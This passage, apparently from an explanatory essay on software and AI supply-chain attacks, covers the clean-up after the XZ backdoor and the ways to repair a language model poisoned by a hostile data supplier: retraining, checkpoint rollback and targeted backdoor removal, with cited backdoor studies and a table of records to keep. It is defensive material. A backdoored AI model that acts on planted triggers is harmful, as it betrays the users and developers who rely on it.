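The project can then roll back to a version it trusts, though that version may be hard to identify. Debian returned to XZ 5.4.5 on 28 March, before the public knew about the backdoor. But Tan had built and signed the original 5.4.5 package too. *XZ 5.6.x are backdoored and present in many systems* (jpluimers, 2024) quotes a Debian discussion in which someone proposed going back to 5.3.1, which contained none of his changes. That would have undone a later security fix and broken dpkg, the program that installs Debian's packages. Debian stayed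 with 5.4.5 for 11 weeks, until it adopted the cleaned version, 5.6.2. Nobody could have been sure in March that 5.4.5 was clean, though Collin's review later found nothing malicious in it.

Users need a warning at the same time, through a channel the hostile contributor can't edit. The warning should list the affected versions and their hashes, and explain what to do besides updating. Uninstalling Axios, for example, would not have been enough, so Larsen and colleagues advised anyone who found the malicious package to assume the attackers had compromised the whole machine, restore it to a known good state, and replace every password and key on it.

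### The XZ clean-up

Przymus and Durieux describe the clean-up as a review of almost three years of commits. Collin's published notes review the commits from December 2022 to March 2024, a period that began after Tan had started merging changes himself. Collin posted a first draft on 15 April, and the finished notes and clean releases on 29 May, two months after Freund's public warning.

Collin removed the effects of the eight malicious commits, along with all the ifunc code, which wasn't malicious but was complicated to maintain. The malicious files remain in the repository's history, where they are harmless on their own. His review had limits. He skipped the folder that holds the project's GitHub settings, for example, and he was checking work he had often helped write. A second reviewer with no part in the original decisions would have made the result more convincing.

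Still, Collin could finish the job because each commit had a name and a date, a programmer could read most of them, and he could delete a bad one without rewriting the rest of the program.

### Repairing a model

Removing a hostile supplier's files from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from them. Each example slightly changes a large number of weights, and every later example changes them again, so the developer cannot delete the supplier's influence separately. They can instead retrain without the data, return to an earlier checkpoint, or try to remove the unwanted behaviour.

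Retraining from scratch is the most reliable option because it doesn't require anyone to know what the attacker planted. The developer has to exclude everything that depended on the supplier, including any filter trained on the supplier's labels and any text written by an earlier version of the poisoned model. For a small model, this may cost less than a few days of an engineer's time. The largest models cost many millions of dollars to train, so their developers will be strongly tempted to try another method.

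Returning to an earlier checkpoint is as reliable as retraining if the checkpoint was saved before training reached the first bad example. Suppose a run saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and used the supplier's data only after the 80th. Repeating the last fifth without that data would take about 20% of the original computing. This works best for data from annotation firms, because developers normally use it in post-training and can return to the model from before that stage.

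Rolling back to a checkpoint saved before the bad data works badly for ordinary pre-training data, which developers usually shuffle. If 250 bad documents are spread at random through a run, the first will appear on average about 0.4% of the way through (1 ÷ 251), probably before the first of 100 checkpoints. A developer could keep data from less trusted suppliers in a separate block near the end, so that removing it would take little retraining. But later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and this order would leave less of that training after the block. Changing the order of the data might also affect the model's quality.

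Targeted removal takes the fewest resources but has the weakest evidence behind it. Souly and colleagues cut one backdoor's success rate to below 30% with only about 100 corrective examples, but an attacker could still use a backdoor that works a quarter of the time. They also knew exactly what they had planted. A developer without that knowledge would probably need far more clean training, and the backdoor might survive it, as Hubinger's did.

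Targeted removal is also hard to verify, because the developer has to rely on tests and no current test can prove that a backdoor is gone. The same would apply to machine unlearning, a family of methods for making a model forget chosen training data. After retraining or returning to a clean checkpoint, the developer can rely mainly on records of which data went in. Those records may be incomplete, but an outsider can at least check them.

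On this evidence, targeted removal is a reasonable temporary measure when the developer knows the trigger and the behaviour. If the supplier contributed only to post-training, the developer should return to the checkpoint before that stage. If the supplier's data was used throughout pre-training, the developer has to choose between retraining the model and withdrawing it. Neither option repairs copies that other people have already fine-tuned, merged or compressed, so the developer should also warn the publishers of those copies.

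### Records to keep beforehand

All of these repairs depend on information that a project can't recreate after an attack.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Supplier and hash of every document, example and rating | Removing everything one supplier provided |
| The order in which training used the data | Finding the last checkpoint before the first bad example |
| Regular checkpoints, with the extra files needed to resume training | Returning to an earlier state |
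| Exact versions of training code, filters and settings | Repeating the run with only the data changed |
| A log of who received, used and approved each right | Listing what a hostile contributor touched |
| Hashes of released files, and contacts for known republishers | Warning users and finding copies |

Checkpoints take the most space. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a checkpoint that the team can resume training from might take about 100 gigabytes, so 20 of them would need about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. For much larger models, a developer might keep only a few checkpoints, which should include the one from just before post-training.

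Contributors shouldn't be able to edit the records of their own work. For a small project, it is usually enough to copy each log daily to separate storage controlled by someone outside the training team. The team can test the arrangement once a year by choosing a supplier at random and trying to produce, within a day, a list of everything that supplier provided and the last checkpoint saved before training on any of it.
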